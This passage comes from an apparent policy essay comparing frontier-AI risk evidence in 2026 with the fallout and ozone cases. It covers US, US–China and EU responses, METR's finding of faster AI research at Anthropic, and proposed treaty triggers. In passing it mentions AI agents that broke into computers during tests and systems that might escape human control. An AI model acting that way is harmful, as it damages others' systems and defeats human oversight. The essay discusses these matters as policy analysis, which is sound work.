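The letter is evidence of what insiders believe, not a new finding about harm. Their belief deserves some weight because a slowdown could cost them money. But the companies have not always supported binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for required outside audits.

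Later warnings were blunter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. On 23 September Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules.

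### What Washington did, and why it refused limits

Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. The evidence had therefore reached the American government. The main official steps of 2026 differed greatly in legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order on early government access to new models | Voluntary for developers |
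| June and July | US restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Compulsory but temporary |
| July | Agreement by 29 countries to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Creates a body, with few clear commitments |
| September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political promise |
| October | European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Sent under a binding law |
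| November | US–China understanding on military AI | Political promise |
| November | Decision in Geneva to develop rules for autonomous weapons | Undecided whether the rules will bind |

The order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In practice the administration went further. Anthropic had to suspend two new models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of another model after finding it had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. This is the clearest American case of evidence changing a decision, because officials acted on a finding about a particular model, although they restricted only who could use the models and not what the companies could build.

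Export controls also keep valuable technology from rivals, and evidence that a model could harm an enemy makes a government want it more. On 5 June, three days after the order on access, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

Trump has given several reasons for refusing limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", apparently meaning that the Justice Department could deal with any misuse. He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails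 because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a different reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Trump thinks a treaty would prevent little harm and have major drawbacks, while Bessent doubts that China would comply. Further incidents might change Trump's mind about the danger, but they would not resolve Bessent's doubt.

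### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although the Biden administration had held AI talks with China in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

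Both governments confirmed the plan after the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China writes "AI". The governments promised a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

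The incidents probably influenced this step. American officials proposed the channel about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and it is meant for the kind of event OpenAI disclosed. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also says that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the summit agenda. The executives' appeal to the Security Council is a less likely cause, since China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the New York talks two days before the appeal.

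Trade and rivalry are the main alternative explanations. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the AI talks took place within consultations on trade, and that the same summit produced promises on tariffs, coal and military communications. Both leaders wanted a friendly visit, and an incident channel was easy to announce. Rivalry also gave them a reason to want one. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Public opinion probably mattered less. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought Western publics worried most about losing jobs, which an incident channel would not prevent.

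The two governments might still have resumed talks on AI without the summer's incidents, but they would have had less reason to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel was also easy to agree to, since neither side had to give up any AI system or slow its research. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also cannot report an incident until the developer has noticed it, and in July OpenAI took days to do so.

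### Shenzhen and military AI

Bessent expected more from the November talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Trump and Xi met three days later in Shenzhen. Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*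 (2026) mentions nuclear risks and energy among the declaration's subjects, but not AI.

The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends that idea, so the incidents of 2026 are at most part of the reason for it.

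The American and Chinese positions fit the two countries' interests. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The United States rejects global rules, while China calls for cooperation and wants looser controls on chips. Some poorer countries fear that safety rules would keep the technology from them. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Even Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, told the council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. He said his team had defended itself with a freely available Chinese model.

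On 21 November governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. They did not decide whether to make the rules legally binding, which the United States and Russia have long opposed. The talks had begun 13 years earlier, so the disclosures about frontier AI cannot explain why they started. The growing use of drones in war is a likelier reason for the new urgency than an incident in a software test.

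### Europe's inquiry

In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

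The incidents clearly prompted these questions. But the Commission could send them only because legislators had passed the AI Act two years earlier, and the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models had begun on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The EU also had less to lose than the United States, because both companies are American.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has so far only asked for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. However, the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think it could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during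 internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law covers this.

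## Whether AI evidence could work as ozone or fallout evidence did

Frontier AI differs from the ozone and fallout cases in ways that mostly make it less likely that evidence will lead to a treaty. There is no agreement on what to measure, the companies hold most of the data, and halting development would cost far more than giving up CFCs did. But a loss of control over AI would endanger every country, and only a few companies would have to stop.

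### Seven features compared

| Feature | Fallout, 1954–1963 | Ozone, 1985–1990 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed quantity | Strontium-90 per gram of calcium | Ozone overhead, in Dobson units | None |
| Known cause | For the fallout, but not for individual cancers | Proved by 1988 | For some incidents; the feared catastrophe has not happened |
| Similar harm to rivals | Yes | Yes | From loss of control, but not from hostile use |
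| Cost of stopping | Low | Low | High |
| Substitute | Underground tests | Other chemicals | Existing AI models, in part |
| Visible breaches | Yes | Large ones | Large training runs, but hardly any research |
| Holders of the data | Mostly governments | Mostly public scientists | Mostly the companies |

The nearest AI equivalent of the ozone readings from Halley Bay is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI speeds up AI research, people have less time to notice and correct problems.

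Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level on an index that combines many tests of ability. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that range, two years would bring between 2.2 and 5.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The index also measures ability, so governments still have to work out how much danger a given score means. Surveys do not solve this problem either. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

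Attribution is easier for a single incident. OpenAI traced July's break-ins to its own agents within days. But Finke notes that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. He cites a database of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Predicted AI catastrophes, like nuclear winter, have not happened, so nobody can trace their cause.

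Some dangers from AI would harm some states more than their rivals. A model that finds security flaws threatens computers everywhere, but the first state to have it can repair its own systems and attack others'.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting frontier development. They concede that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets and would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

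The proposed substitute would be existing AI. People could keep using current models, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The nuclear powers got better terms in the 1963 test ban, since they could continue testing underground.

Outsiders could detect some breaches because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking these chips and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. But researchers also improve AI by finding better algorithms, and the plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to police that work. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an illustrative rate, then after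 two years a model trained within the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today.

### Who holds the evidence

Joseph Farman's team could publish its ozone readings without a CFC maker's permission, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish what it saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The unreleased models made it untenable to argue that the pace of AI progress had not changed apart from one jump. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

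Companies can also describe uncertain results selectively. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the figure might plausibly be above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

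Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

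The Atomic Energy Commission also held most of the fallout data, but fallout landed on pastures across the country, so volunteers in St. Louis could collect teeth for testing. Outsiders can test an AI model only after its release, unless the developer gives them access earlier. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In a written answer, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), the British government still says that its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release. It adds that the prime minister wants international agreement on four "guardrails".

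Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access, but other developers may refuse such visits if governments punish companies for what the visits reveal. Access therefore probably has to be compulsory to be dependable.

### Why AI evidence could be decisive

A system that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so every government would have its own reason to support limits. But climate change also harms every country, so a shared threat may not be enough to produce agreement. A leader may also trust his own country's developers and fear only the rival's, and would then have reason to respond to evidence of danger by trying to stay ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could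 destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an understanding of what would keep them both secure.

The small number of leading developers also helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Two governments could therefore slow frontier AI development considerably, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also had only two parties. On Dlal's forum page, one participant called the Montreal Protocol a solution to "an exceptionally easy problem", with few factories and easy substitutes. Another replied that only a handful of companies build frontier AI, but didn't address the lack of easy substitutes.

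Bessent objected that China would not pause. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on lessons from climate policy, notes that campaigners once saw China as a wrecker but that it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. That is a good reason not to treat a rival's position as fixed. But China could make money from solar panels, while a limit on AI would require it to give something up.

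An incident could also push states toward a treaty on AI, as the ozone hole did for CFCs, though a shock can prompt a radical proposal without getting it adopted. Hatz summarizes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb made governments take seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

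July's break-ins were a smaller shock and had less effect. The ozone hole came back every spring, and no company could repair it. But after an AI incident, a developer can fix the fault and announce that the problem is over, which makes it easier for governments to wait. An incident that nobody could quickly contain would be more persuasive, but also much more dangerous.

### Why it might not be

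The benefits of AI are large and immediate, and governments that want growth and better medicine will be reluctant to delay them. Supporters of a limit can answer that it would leave existing AI in use and only postpone the gains from stronger systems. That answer is fair if the delay is short, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. In the rule pL > C, a new finding can therefore raise both L and C, because C includes any military advantage a state gives up. The numbers here are illustrative, including the 50 per cent chance that others comply.

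| What the government believes | L | pL | C | Does it gain by joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moderately dangerous | 100 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| AI is also a powerful weapon | 200 | 100 | 120 | No |
| Nobody can control that weapon | 200 | 100 | 40 | Yes |

The last row contains the best reply. An army gains little from a system that will not follow orders, so evidence that developers cannot control their models lowers C, much as doubts about biological weapons did in 1969. Tests of whether developers can control a model may therefore help a treaty more than tests of its capabilities. But the evidence would have to show that the problem is hard to fix, because generals will otherwise expect engineers to solve it.

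Proof may also come too late. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the paper on the ozone hole appeared. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubled every four to seven months, the rate given by the UN panel, it would grow between 16-fold and 128-fold in that time.

Supporters of early action reply that governments need not wait for proof, and did not wait for it in Montreal in 1987. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Montreal is a real precedent, but precaution was inexpensive then.

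### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her review includes Toby Ord's study of the wartime atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite heavy security. Ord concludes that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving its developers little time for safety work at the end. Hatz's argument is a sensible defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives negotiators few nuclear treaties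 to copy. The critics' point about general use is the hardest to answer, because civilian institutions such as hospitals and banks did not depend on atmospheric bomb tests in 1963.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other American researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They wanted rules to follow from scientific understanding of the risks, including how much danger AI adds beyond older tools such as web search. They also wanted governments to help produce that evidence, for example by requiring more transparency. California's governor had just vetoed a bill on the most expensive AI models, and many of its opponents considered the dangers speculative.

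Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in 2025 that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They compared demands for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and argued that regulation should first aim to make companies reveal what they know. Both groups want more disclosure, and they differ mainly on what governments should do until they have more evidence.

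That depends partly on the stakes. If a limit would prevent a catastrophe, it is worth having when

chance of catastrophe > cost of the limit ÷ loss from the catastrophe

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, a chance above 1 per cent is enough to justify acting. Sceptics can accept this and still object that nobody knows how to tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent one.

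Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He notes that failing a test of biology knowledge suggests a model is safe, but passing one does not prove it can help an amateur make a weapon. He therefore suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts using AI could make one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". But the British institute says current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a moratorium. The weakness of Righetti's approach is that development continues while the tests are under way.

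### Limits that depend on findings

Some proposed treaties would set a procedure before the science is settled. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and let a network of national safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Governments could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they would still need to agree on the computing threshold for audits. The lowest thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, because nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous model. Cooperation collapsed under that kind of uncertainty in the threshold experiment.

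Finke reverses the order of the ozone treaties. Governments would limit computing first and spend five years working out what findings would justify relaxing the limit. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. He grades possible conditions for relaxing it:

| Condition | Accuracy as a guide to risk | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
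| No AI incidents | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium |

Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents. An absence of incidents under the limits would not show that development would be safe without them.

White mentions in her letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of trigger for national legislation, a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, METR's analyses could support a finding that progress was within the limit or over it, because their results range from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, even though they were measuring a single physical quantity.

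Governments may also ignore a trigger they have accepted, as the International Whaling Commission did when it missed its own 1964 deadline for following its outside experts' findings. The Montreal Protocol's regular scientific assessments have worked better, but its parties still decide for themselves how to respond to each one.
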